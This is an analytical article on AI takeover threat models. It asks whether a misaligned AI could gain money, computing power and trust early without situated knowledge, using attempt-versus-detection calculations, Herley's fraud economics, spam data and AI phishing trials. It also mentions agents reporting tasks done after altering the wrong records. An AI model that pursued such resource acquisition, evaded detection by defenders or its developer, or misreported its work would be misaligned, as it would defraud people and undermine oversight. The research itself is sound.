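# How much knowledge of the world an AI would need to acquire money, computing power and trust

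## The argument that early steps forgive ignorance

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity. The AI is usually assumed to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A takeover scenario is a published, step-by-step account of how this might happen. Many scenarios start with fairly modest steps and introduce weapons and robots only later. In the early steps, the AI earns or steals some money, gets computing power, or wins the trust of people who can act on its behalf.

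Sceptics of these scenarios think an AI would have to know a great deal about the world to get through the early steps, and that it could not have read most of this anywhere. Their opponents answer that an AI could get through those steps without knowing much, and that detailed knowledge matters only near the end.

### The sceptic's claim

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the sceptical case in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). In chess, the whole board is visible and the rules are simple, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. Lee thinks this example has misled people about everything else. He argues that inventing a product or running an organisation takes knowledge at least as much as computing power, and that knowledge of one subject doesn't turn into knowledge of another. Knowing French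 literature well, for example, won't help anyone design a rocket. People also get much of their knowledge by trying things, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

Lee ends by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the facts they needed were scattered across the economy. Lee says a lot of economically important knowledge is still in people's heads and in private databases. He expects no single AI system to take over, even though he thinks AI systems may well surpass people at almost every cognitive task.

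Others have made narrower versions of the complaint. *Contra EY*, a reply to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that the AI in his scenario carries out a novel plan without the trial and error that human inventors need. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gave up her earlier doubt that machines would become fully intelligent, but she still held that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

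The sceptics add that people would notice the failures. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that flawed AI systems could attack too early and fail, and that these "warning shots" would frighten people into action before a more capable system is ready. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counters that a superintelligence does not make clumsy mistakes, so any warning would almost have to come from a much dumber AI.

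These two positions differ less than they seem to, since both expect the clumsy attempts to come from weaker systems. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be no such warnings, an assumption that looks weaker now that actual models have turned out to have uneven abilities. Weaker systems matter more to the question of how much knowledge an AI needs, because an AI that makes no mistakes would gain little from early steps that forgive them.

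"Knowledge" covers two different things in this dispute. General knowledge is the kind available in books, code and public text, and a trained model may already have it. A textbook can explain, for example, that a supplier sends an invoice with an amount and a due date, somebody at the customer's firm approves it, and the accounts department pays. Situated knowledge is knowledge of particular people, institutions, places or current conditions that public text does not supply. A supplier chasing a late payment from one particular firm needs to know who approves invoices there, whether she is on holiday, and whether the owner insists on seeing anything above a certain sum. The border between the two kinds can shift, as when a firm puts its staff directory online, but the sceptic's claim is about situated knowledge.

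### The counterargument in four premises

The counterargument grants that an AI would start out short of situated knowledge. It then needs all of the following:

1. The early steps are generic. A generic strategy is a way of gaining resources that works in much the same form against many targets or in many places.
2. The early steps can succeed without situated knowledge.
3. Failures at the early steps do not end the plan, because a failed attempt costs little and does not prevent the next one.
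4. The gains from the early steps buy or reveal the situated knowledge that later steps need.

The claim that early steps are generic would be weaker if the people who succeed at them turned out to tailor every attempt, because what looks like one repeated strategy would then be many different ones. This would be the case if most income from fraud came from victims whom the fraudster had studied individually, or if small firms survived mainly on contacts in a single town.

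A strategy can be generic and still require situated knowledge, so the list separates the two. Lending at interest works the same way in every town, but a lender who cannot tell who will repay goes broke anywhere. The evidence against premise 2 would therefore be a record of newcomers who knew every public fact and followed the standard method, but mostly lost money.

Evidence about tripwires could weaken premise 3. Tripwires are checks that an ignorant or dishonest attempt is likely to set off, such as identity checks or fraud alerts. If a failed attempt usually leads a bank to close the account and warn other banks, the next attempt is harder, and if investigators trace the failure to the AI, it may not get another attempt. Human criminals are an imperfect guide here, because other fraudsters carry on when the police catch one, whereas the copies of an AI model may all run on one company's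 servers. In that case, a single failure that investigators trace to the model could stop every copy at once.

Premises 2 and 3 also trade off against each other. An AI that loses almost nothing on each attempt can tolerate a low success rate by trying many times, but it has to be right almost every time if a single failure would end its efforts.

Lee's argument is strongest against premise 4. He expects armed forces and defence contractors, who know how to make weapons, to keep that knowledge from a rogue AI, and money is no use if nobody will sell. His comparison with Hayek's planners helps him less than he thinks, because a planner has to gather scattered knowledge in one office, while a buyer in a market can pay the person who already has it and never learn it. Evidence against the premise would be a history of rich outsiders who failed because they lacked local understanding, or cases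 in which large sums attracted attention faster than they bought competence.

### Why money is useful, and why that does not make it easy to get

Writers on AI risk usually use instrumental convergence to explain why an AI would seek money. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as money, computing power and safety from shutdown. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the pursuit of such means a "drive", a tendency that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

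Omohundro's favourite illustration, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He reasons that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals of getting both, and a goal that looks harmless ends up giving it a reason to rob banks. The robot also has reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer, and to seek information by trade or spying, which implies that it starts without some of the information it needs.

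The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more exactly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise the chance of reaching the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, better cognition, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people can do something for its usefulness without feeling any urge to do it, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

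Some philosophers doubt even this much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance, but he does not find that such an agent is more likely than not to make choices that help it acquire resources. Critics answer that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which are the actions at issue.

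Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that money would be useful to an AI, it does not follow that an AI could get it. Nearly everyone would find more money useful, but most people are not rich. If anything, the usefulness of money is a reason to expect difficulty, because people compete for and guard whatever serves almost every goal. Bostrom makes a similar point when he notes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that seeking more is not worth the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar powers. He was writing about space colonisation, but a newcomer to an online market is in much the same position.

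Bostrom's paper also contains, in a footnote, a good tool for saying what it means for a step to forgive ignorance. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it:

value of information = E[result of best choice, informed] − E[result of best choice, uninformed]

Information that would never change a decision is worth nothing on this measure. Suppose one firm in a hundred will buy a translation service, and each sale brings in $100. If an offer by email costs 10 cents, an ignorant seller can write to every firm and make an average of 90 cents per firm. A seller who knew in advance which firms would buy would make just under a dollar, so her knowledge is worth about 10 cents per firm. Now suppose each offer requires a visit that costs $20. The ignorant seller would lose an average of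 $19 per firm, so he makes no offers. The informed seller visits only the buyers and makes an average of 80 cents across all the firms. Her whole profit now comes from situated knowledge, although the service and the customers are the same.

So whether a step is knowledge-light (it usually succeeds without situated knowledge) or knowledge-heavy (it usually fails without it) depends a good deal on the consequences of a wrong guess. In real cases, a wrong guess may also set off an alarm, and that risk is harder to quantify than a visit.

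### Claims that the money would come easily

Instrumental convergence doesn't show that an AI would find money easy to get, so that claim needs its own argument. Much of the argument for it consists of brief remarks in comment threads. One commenter reasoned that people already steal cryptocurrency and run ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays), so a superintelligence would find such crimes easier. The commenter added that some people already make a lot of money online through crime, investment or gambling, and that a superintelligence with only an internet connection should be many orders of magnitude better at it.

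The sceptic in that exchange accepted that the AI could steal the money, but doubted that it could avoid raising an alarm somewhere. He also pointed out that many steps remain between stolen cryptocurrency and anything that could defeat humanity. His opponent replied that discovery would not matter once the AI was too powerful or too widespread to stop. Neither spent much time on whether the money would be easy to get. A reader replying to Lee similarly wrote that an AI with a use for money and power "could surely figure out a way to get some".

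The argument uses "surely" where it needs evidence. That some people get rich online does not show how many tried, or how much the winners owed to contacts and inside information. The inference also depends on the AI being superintelligent, so it leaves open how the weaker systems that come first would fare. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay whose author takes sudden takeover very seriously, described existing AIs as nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. That is far harder than an opening step, but those models fell short despite having plenty of general knowledge about business.

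A scenario about a language model that a company trains to maximise profit offers a better reason to expect the early steps to be easy. The model turns to hacking because it sometimes requires very little contact with people. Dealing with people slows the model down, since some of them want to meet in person before they trust anyone. The model gets the idea from old news reports about hackers who made fortunes. If situated knowledge is mostly knowledge of people, a model that can avoid dealing with them needs much less of it.

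Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* likewise expects an AI to begin over the internet, most likely by hacking, bribing and impersonating, and to need ways of directing people only later. The same AI, the essay argues, could do nothing of interest in a data centre in the Amazon jungle, and might do little more in seventeenth-century London. It has an opening today because firms rent computing power to fairly anonymous customers and people conduct their relationships through screens. On this view, the early steps forgive ignorance because of the AI's surroundings, which can change. But Nintil defines its AI as having a far more accurate model of the world than any human has, at least where competition for resources is concerned, and so assumes away the ignorance that worries Lee.

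Sceptics have mostly not challenged claims about these early steps either. Fodor's *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, for instance, concentrates on research, weapons and the manipulation of large groups.

### Knowing which paths exist

An AI can take even the most forgiving step only if it knows the step exists. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) includes this condition among the prerequisites for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover, which he sorts into three groups.

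- Agential prerequisites: the AI can make and carry out plans, planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, it sticks to a plan well enough to execute it, and its search over plans includes plans for takeover.
- Goal-content prerequisites: the AI cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use.
- Incentives: the AI prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative. This depends on how much it values each outcome, what it is averse to doing along the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how bad it would find failure.

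To search over plans, an AI has to know enough about the world to recognise the paths to takeover and the benefits of following them. Less obviously, it also needs this knowledge to estimate its chances of success, which Carlsmith assumes it does reasonably well. An AI that has no idea how closely a bank watches new accounts cannot do that. It may pass up a good opportunity, or it may act too soon and make the botched attempt that titotal expects.

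Carlsmith intends the framework to cover milder aims too, such as pursuing resources, so the goal can be "get some money" instead of "take over the world". That goal requires much less knowledge. Training on public text exposes any model to the fact that people sell software, trade shares and rent out servers. Recognising that these ways to make money exist takes only general knowledge, though judging the odds of success with any one of them may take more.

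The number of paths matters as well. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, the classic argument for AI risk depends heavily on the premise that some AIs could take over very easily and by a very wide variety of methods. If there are only a few methods, and they often fail, the AI has to weigh the consequences of failure and can no longer count on finding a route that avoids everything it is averse to doing. Similarly, an AI with a hundred workable ways to make money can be ignorant of ninety-five of them and still succeed, whereas if only one way works, it has to know that one.

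Carlsmith also observes that a takeover need not begin with an AI that wants one. The AI may at first want only somewhat more freedom or resources, as people often do. It could take the early steps without knowing how the later ones would work, and would need to recognise a path to takeover only once it had the money.

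## How repeated attempts can make up for missing knowledge

Lee's example of Edison also counts against his argument. Edison made up for what he didn't know by testing one filament after another. He lost little when a filament failed, he could see that it had failed, the other materials were still as good as before, and nobody closed his laboratory over it. An AI can likewise make up for missing knowledge in an early step of a takeover scenario if it loses little when an attempt fails, it has many independent targets, feedback is quick, and no single failure ends the plan.

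The less an AI loses with each failure, the more attempts it can make. The ignorant translation seller, for instance, could approach every firm by email but not in person.

Targets are independent if failing with one doesn't change the chance of success with the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance and 300 give a 95% chance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this formula on language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems, and on repeated attempts to trick models into answering 159 harmful requests. The formula held for each problem or request, but the average success rate improved much more slowly, because p was so tiny for a small fraction of them that many attempts still failed.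 Repetition does little for an AI whose ignorance makes p that small. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give only a 0.1% chance.

An AI also has to know which attempts worked. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model repeated attempts at a set of software problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They note that such gains are directly useful in fields like coding, where a program can check the answers. Selling has a similar check, since the customer either pays or doesn't. Office work often has no such check. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) on simulated business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. Many failed runs ended without a visible error, and an agent might change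 the wrong customer's record while reporting that it had finished the job.

### A calculation with attempts and detection

The last condition is the hardest to meet fully, because most failures carry some risk of discovery. A simple calculation shows how much of this risk an ignorant AI could bear. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured detection rates.

Suppose an AI makes one attempt after another, and each succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, defenders (a bank's fraud team, say, or the AI's own developer) catch the failure with probability q, and the plan is over. If they miss it, the AI tries again. Let S be the chance that the AI succeeds before anyone catches it. It may succeed at once, with probability p. Or it may fail unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), which puts it back where it started with the same chance S:

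S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

This assumes that p and q never change, that attempts are independent, that defenders never catch a successful attempt, and that the AI never runs out of targets or money.

An AI with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt (p) then has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding if defenders have a 0.1% chance of catching each failure (q), but only a 17% chance if q is 5%. If situated knowledge raises p to 10%, those chances become 99% and 69%. The knowledge adds 8 percentage points when q is 0.1% and 52 when q is 5%, so it matters more when defenders are more likely to catch failures.

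If an AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its odds of success are p to (1 − p)q, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that defenders catch a failure. For small p, this is roughly the ratio of p to q. An AI that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about an even chance overall if defenders catch 1% of its failures. Raising p from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, and so does making failures 11 times less likely to be caught. An AI that lacks much of the relevant knowledge can therefore still have good odds against a badly guarded target.

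An AI may need more than one success, since a single sale or gullible contact gains it little. If it needs 20, and has the same independent chance S of achieving each one, its chance of achieving all 20 is S to the 20th power.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Successes needed | Defenders catch 0.1% of failures | Defenders catch 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 91% | 17% |
| 10% | 1 | 99% | 69% |
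| 1% | 20 | 15% | practically zero |
| 10% | 20 | 84% | 0.06% |

An AI with little knowledge can be likely to complete a step once but still struggle to repeat it. When q is 0.1%, knowledge makes little difference to the chance of a single success, but it raises the chance of achieving 20 successes from 15% to 84%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) used the same reasoning to explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. He treated a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so doubling its length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. His model fitted results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, about as well as METR's own curve did.

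By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would make the 20th power too pessimistic. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curves can't show this. If some tasks are easier than others, the combined results can look exactly as if the rate were falling, even when it stays constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao compared such runs and found no AI with a clearly falling rate, although the comparison rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

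### Copies that fail together

In practice, AI agents' successes and failures are far from independent. Li and colleagues gave each AI 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, and restored the simulated company's records after every attempt so that no failure affected later ones. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.70% of attempts overall, but it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. If every attempt had had an independent 51.70% chance of success, the model would have succeeded all 20 times on about two tasks in a million. It actually did so on 10.93% of tasks. It also failed all 20 attempts on about 11% of tasks, which would have been about as unlikely.

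So correlation makes a long run of successes more likely than the 20th power implies, but it also makes a first success less likely. Take the AI that succeeds on 1% of attempts while defenders catch 0.1% of its failures. Suppose the 1% is an average over a one-in-ten chance that the AI's method is sound and works on 10% of attempts, and a nine-in-ten chance that it rests on a mistake and never works. The overall chance of success then falls from 91% to about 10%, because repeating a mistaken method achieves nothing.

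Copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, most of which each AI had attempted several times. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Part of the gap arises because some tasks are harder than their length suggests, and an AI that approaches a thousand different customers will meet more variety than one that attempts the same task a thousand times. Still, a failed first run is a reason to expect the second to fail too. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right.

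Using models from other companies helps an AI overcome its own blind spots less than one would hope. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. Models from different companies also tend to pick the same wrong answers, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

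*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on the baseline for independence and on the choice of models and questions. For example, models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is hard for everyone, rather than because they share a particular flaw. This distinction matters for understanding the models, but it matters little for an AI deciding whether to try again, because a second attempt is likely to fail in either case.

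### Detection after success, and learning on both sides

Defenders can also catch an AI after it has succeeded. If they do so with probability r, and being caught also ends the plan, the chance of a lasting success is S × (1 − r). With r at 5%, the 91% chance from the first calculation falls to 86%, and the 15% chance of 20 successes falls to about 5%.

The risk of discovery probably grows with the size of the gain. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security specialist Richard Bejtlich points out that as a break-in spreads to more systems, someone is more likely to discover it. So although people who defend computer networks often complain that an intruder has to get past them only once, the intruder still has to avoid discovery afterwards. An AI that needs a lot of money or computing power can't always stop at a small success that nobody notices.

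Defenders also learn from failed attempts. Suppose nobody ever catches the AI, but its targets learn a little from each attempt, so its chance of success falls by a hundredth of its current value each time. The chance is 1% on the first attempt, 0.99% on the second and about 0.98% on the third. If it stayed at 1%, the AI would succeed eventually. With this slow decline, the AI has only a 63% chance of succeeding, however long it tries. Defenders learn more easily when copies of the AI share mistakes, because a bank that recognises one copy's error can look for the same error elsewhere.

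The AI also learns from failed attempts, which is why trial and error appeals to anyone short of knowledge. Suppose an AI's chance of success per attempt starts at 1% and rises to 10% after 20 failures that nobody catches. If defenders catch 5% of failures, its overall chance is 32%, compared with 17% if it never learned and 69% if it had known enough to start at 10%. There is a 59% chance that defenders stop it during the first 20 attempts, before its chance per attempt improves. If they catch only 0.1% of failures, its overall chance with the same learning is about 97%. An AI can acquire situated knowledge by trial and error where failure is safe, but that is where it needs the knowledge least. Practice there would help with dangerous targets only if the lessons carried over.

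### Why rivals would drive down the return

An AI that succeeds at a method may still make very little money from it. If a method needs no special knowledge, other people can use it too, and the more people use it, the less each earns. Newcomers keep arriving until the average return is no better than they could get elsewhere, a process economists call free entry.

Suppose customers spend $1 million a year on some simple online service, and the people able to provide it could earn $20,000 a year in other jobs. With ten providers, each makes $100,000, which attracts more. Entry stops at 50 providers, when each makes $20,000. In general it stops when

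R(E) = a × E

where E is everyone's total effort, R(E) is the revenue it brings in, and a is the cost of a unit of effort, including the income people give up elsewhere.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied this reasoning to phishing, in which thieves use fake messages to obtain people's passwords. They argued that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs", whether or not the job is legal. As more thieves take up phishing, each gets a smaller share of the money, and the total also shrinks, much as too many boats deplete a fishing ground. Victims who have lost money also guard the rest more carefully. Returns can even fall below break-even if newcomers believe stories of easy money and keep phishing despite their losses.

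Making more attempts doesn't overcome the effect of competition, which drives down the average return. One prospector in a gold rush may find a fortune while most of the others find almost nothing, but an AI that makes ten thousand attempts will earn something close to the average.

An AI could still profit if its costs were lower than its rivals'. Suppose a copy of it can do one provider's work for $1,000 a year. Once it runs 50 copies, the human providers do better elsewhere and leave, and the AI keeps about $950,000 of the $1 million. The profit lasts until other people can do the work as cheaply. They then keep entering until 1,000 copies each take in $1,000, which only covers their costs. Herley and Florêncio expected the first phishers who cut costs through automation to profit briefly, until the others caught up. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*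 that more automation means a lower barrier to entry and a lower return. The problem would be acute for a misaligned AI if its developer also sold access to the same model, since any customer could then compete with it at about the same cost.

Speed can also help, because rivals take time to enter a market. News of gold in the Klondike reached Seattle in July 1897, and over the next six months more than 100,000 people attempted the journey. By the summer of 1899 the gold was mostly gone. Excess profits lasted longer for English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships in the late 1620s. The work was dangerous, and outsiders underestimated how much bullion Spain was bringing home, but competition still removed those profits within four years. An AI that found a new opportunity and took it within hours could collect all the profits until rivals arrived. It would have to keep finding new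 opportunities, though, and would have less time to profit from each if its rivals used fast AIs too.

Being willing to break the law reduces competition only where few others are willing. Herley and Florêncio observe that illegality doesn't affect earnings as long as there are enough recruits, and they cite low-level drug dealers, who do dangerous work for poor pay. The crimes that pay better because few people compete in them are likely to be those where people fear being caught. An AI has no reason to fear prison, but it may have good reason to fear being shut down, and it would probably face a high q in these crimes.

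## Mass fraud

In mass fraud, a criminal approaches thousands or millions of people in much the same way and hopes that a few will pay. He seems to need little knowledge of them, because an email costs almost nothing, most recipients don't know one another, and a stranger who deletes it does him little harm. Herley and Florêncio's argument about competition is one reason to doubt that the method pays well. Herley later gave another reason, that a fraudster has to work out which strangers are worth his time.

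### When it pays to attack everyone

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers a population of N people, of whom a fraction d, the victim density, would yield a profit if attacked. Attacking someone means spending effort on them beyond sending the first message, for example by answering their emails. The fraudster makes a net gain of G from attacking each profitable target and loses C in wasted effort from attacking anyone else.

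A fraudster who attacks everyone gains G from dN people and loses C on the other (1 − d)N:

expected profit = N × [dG − (1 − d)C]

This is positive only if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, which rearranges to:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are profitable targets, the gain from a success (G) has to be more than 99 times the loss from a failure (C), because each success has to cover the losses from 99 failures. Being rich doesn't make someone a profitable target. Herley points out that everyone knows who the richest people are, and that a thief who steals a banking password but can't get the money out gains nothing and loses C.

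### Choosing whom to attack

When attacking everyone would lose money, the fraudster has to choose his targets. Herley supposes that the fraudster scores each person on whatever he can observe, such as where she lives and works, and attacks everyone above a cut-off. If he raises the cut-off, he wastes less effort on people who would never pay but misses more of those who would.

Let t be the share of profitable targets he attacks, and f the share of everyone else. Lowering the cut-off slightly raises t by Δt, which brings in dN × Δt × G, and raises f by Δf, which costs (1 − d)N × Δf × C. Profit is highest where the two amounts are equal:

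Δt / Δf = [(1 − d) / d] × (C / G)

Herley calls this the optimal operating point. When profitable targets become rarer, the right-hand side rises, so the fraudster must raise his cut-off. He then attacks a smaller share of the few profitable targets that remain, even though he is no worse at recognising them.

In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs. Shown one profitable target and one other person, the fraudster picks the profitable target 90% of the time. His best strategy reaches 82% of profitable targets if they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% if they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in the share of profitable targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

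The drop gets steeper at lower densities. With a gain of 100 times the cost, a fall in density from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. This is Herley's most striking result, but the fraud was already close to worthless at the higher density, where the fraudster could profitably find only about four victims in a population of 200 million.

The same reasoning shows why a generic strategy helps a fraudster. Herley splits one pool of targets into 20 groups, each of which falls for a different trick. Everyone is as vulnerable as before, but each trick now has a twentieth of the victim density, and the fraudster's best strategy finds a seventeenth as many victims in total.

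A fraudster could escape these limits if he were much better at recognising targets, but Herley thinks he would run into a catch-22. He needs examples, perhaps hundreds, to learn what profitable targets look like. He can't find that many when targets are rare unless he already knows how to recognise them, and when targets are common, learning is easy but less necessary.

A fraudster also needs enough money to keep going until he learns what works. Herley describes one with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attack and finds a victim once in a thousand attacks on average. Each success brings in 1,000 times the cost of a failure, yet he has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first one. He also can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan. If he overestimates victim density tenfold and his gains fivefold, and puts his skill at 99% when it is 90%, he can earn almost 7,000 times less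 than he expected. An AI would have the same trouble judging whether a fraud was worth attempting.

### The implausible letter

In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees in advance. Herley used the model to explain why scammers still mention Nigeria even though the story is notorious. In one online collection, 51% of the scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries.

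Sending the email is nearly free, but corresponding with the people who answer it takes a lot of work. The fraudster wastes the most time on people who play along for weeks and then back out. A more believable email would attract more of them. An absurd one puts off nearly everybody except the very gullible, who identify themselves by replying. The fraudster can therefore use a badly written email in place of situated knowledge about who is gullible.

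In Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, the anthropologist Radu Umbres objects that Herley, who counted the emails fraudsters send, has no data on their success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian letters and earn almost nothing, while a few fraudsters who tell other stories make most of the money.

Umbres offers other explanations. The first successful fraudsters were probably Nigerian, and their friends and relatives may have copied them. Local connections may also matter, because some victims travel to check that the deal is real. Umbres recounts a story in which fraudsters received an American visitor in government offices, where one of them posed as a minister. A Nigerian who claimed to be Romanian would struggle to arrange that in Bucharest.

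The objection is sound. It weakens Herley's account of the letter but doesn't affect the break-even rule, which follows from the definitions of d, G and C. Testing his account would require sending both absurd and believable letters and comparing the money received with the hours spent on replies. The thousandfold result is also calculated from assumed bell curves, not measured. Herley complains that published estimates of victims and criminal earnings are little better than speculation.

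Copying is compatible with Herley's explanation, because people can copy a letter that works without knowing why it works. The point about local connections is a bigger problem for the view that an AI could run such frauds without knowing much about the world. If the bigger payments depend on helpful officials and trusted accomplices, then even the best-known mass fraud requires knowledge of particular people and places in its final stage.

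### How cheap AI labour changes the calculation

Much of C, the cost of attacking each target, is labour. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000. If a person can handle each target for $10, attacking everyone breaks even at a victim density of 10/1,010, or about 1%. If an AI can do the same work for 10 cents, the break-even density falls to about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

Cheap labour also reduces the value of knowing whom to attack, as cheap emails did for the translation seller. If 1,000 people in a population of a million were profitable targets, a fraudster who attacked everyone at $10 per attempt would lose about $9 million, so one who couldn't identify the targets would do better not to try. A fraudster with the 90% skill in Herley's example could make about $210,000. At 10 cents per attempt, the unskilled fraudster would make about $900,000 and the skilled one about $921,000.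 The skill would then add only about $21,000, a tenth of what it added at $10 per attempt, and the fraud would be profitable without it.

Less expensive attempts would also make the catch-22 less severe. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, a fraudster who attacks at random needs about 10,000 attempts to find a victim. At $10 per attempt, each example to learn from costs him $100,000. At 10 cents, it costs $1,000, which the victim's money covers. Copies of an AI could also share what they learned from every attempt, whereas Herley notes that a criminal is unlikely to get data from his competitors. An AI that could answer people who later backed out at little cost would have less reason to deter them with an absurd letter.

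Other criminals could make the same savings, so competition would erode the profits. Herley's model also treats the risk of arrest as negligible, but a misaligned AI might have more to lose than a human fraudster. Suppose one failed attempt in 100,000 led investigators to the AI, which then lost something worth $100,000. This risk would add $1 to the cost of each attempt, ten times the cost of labour, and raise the break-even density from 0.01% to 0.11%.

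### Spam, as measured in 2008

The best measurement of response rates for ordinary spam is an old one, *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They altered some of its instructions so that the emails linked to harmless copies of the advertised websites, where the researchers could count visitors.

Over 26 days, Storm's computers sent 347,590,389 of these emails advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The researchers counted 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 visitors went on to the purchase page, or about one buyer per 12.4 million emails sent. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

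Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have taken in about $7,000 a day. They warned other researchers not to apply their response rates elsewhere, and 28 orders is a small sample.

Herley's rule helps explain the economics of this campaign. Commercial spammers charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, and the pharmacy probably kept about half of each sale of nearly $100. At those prices, a spammer needed roughly one buyer per 610,000 emails to break even, and the campaign's sales rate was about 20 times lower. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, for little more than the cost of a few programmers. Someone who knew only the standard method and paid the going rate to use it would have lost money.

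Storm also shows that a fraud can continue even when defenders constantly detect it. About 81% of the computers that reported deliveries appeared on a blacklist of spam senders. Most of these were listed before they received their instructions, and half of the rest were added within 1.5 hours afterwards. Blacklisting reduced deliveries to many domains, but Storm could withstand the loss of individual computers because, by the researchers' estimate, its other campaigns were recruiting thousands of new ones a day.

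### Trials of AI-written phishing

Recent trials have tested spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors each message to its recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients of fully automated AI emails clicked on the link. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails with some human help, and 12% for control emails. About 40% of people in the AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of those who received the human experts' emails.

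Even the control emails attracted clicks at nearly 4,000 times the rate of Storm's pharmacy spam, so the percentages depend heavily on the setting. The comparison between groups is more useful. AI matched the experts without their labour, and tailored messages drew four and a half times as many clicks as the controls. But not everyone who clicks will pay. By Herley's argument, a message that attracts many people who later back out may just give the fraudster more people to deal with.

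*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested phishing emails that AI wrote using public social media data. Participants judged them more realistic and less suspicious than phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The two groups of participants had similar knowledge of phishing. Among the 35 AI emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious. The study measured opinions of emails, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than the trial that counted clicks.

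In these studies, the details that made tailored messages convincing came from public sources or could be found without a human researcher, so the use of tailoring doesn't show that fraud needs situated knowledge. Tailoring used to be expensive because a person had to read about each target. If an AI can do that reading for a few cents, the same generic strategy can produce a different message for each target.

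### AI in romance scams

Romance-baiting scams take much longer. A fraudster befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations and five victims of the scams. Most of the 145 were low-level workers who had been trafficked.

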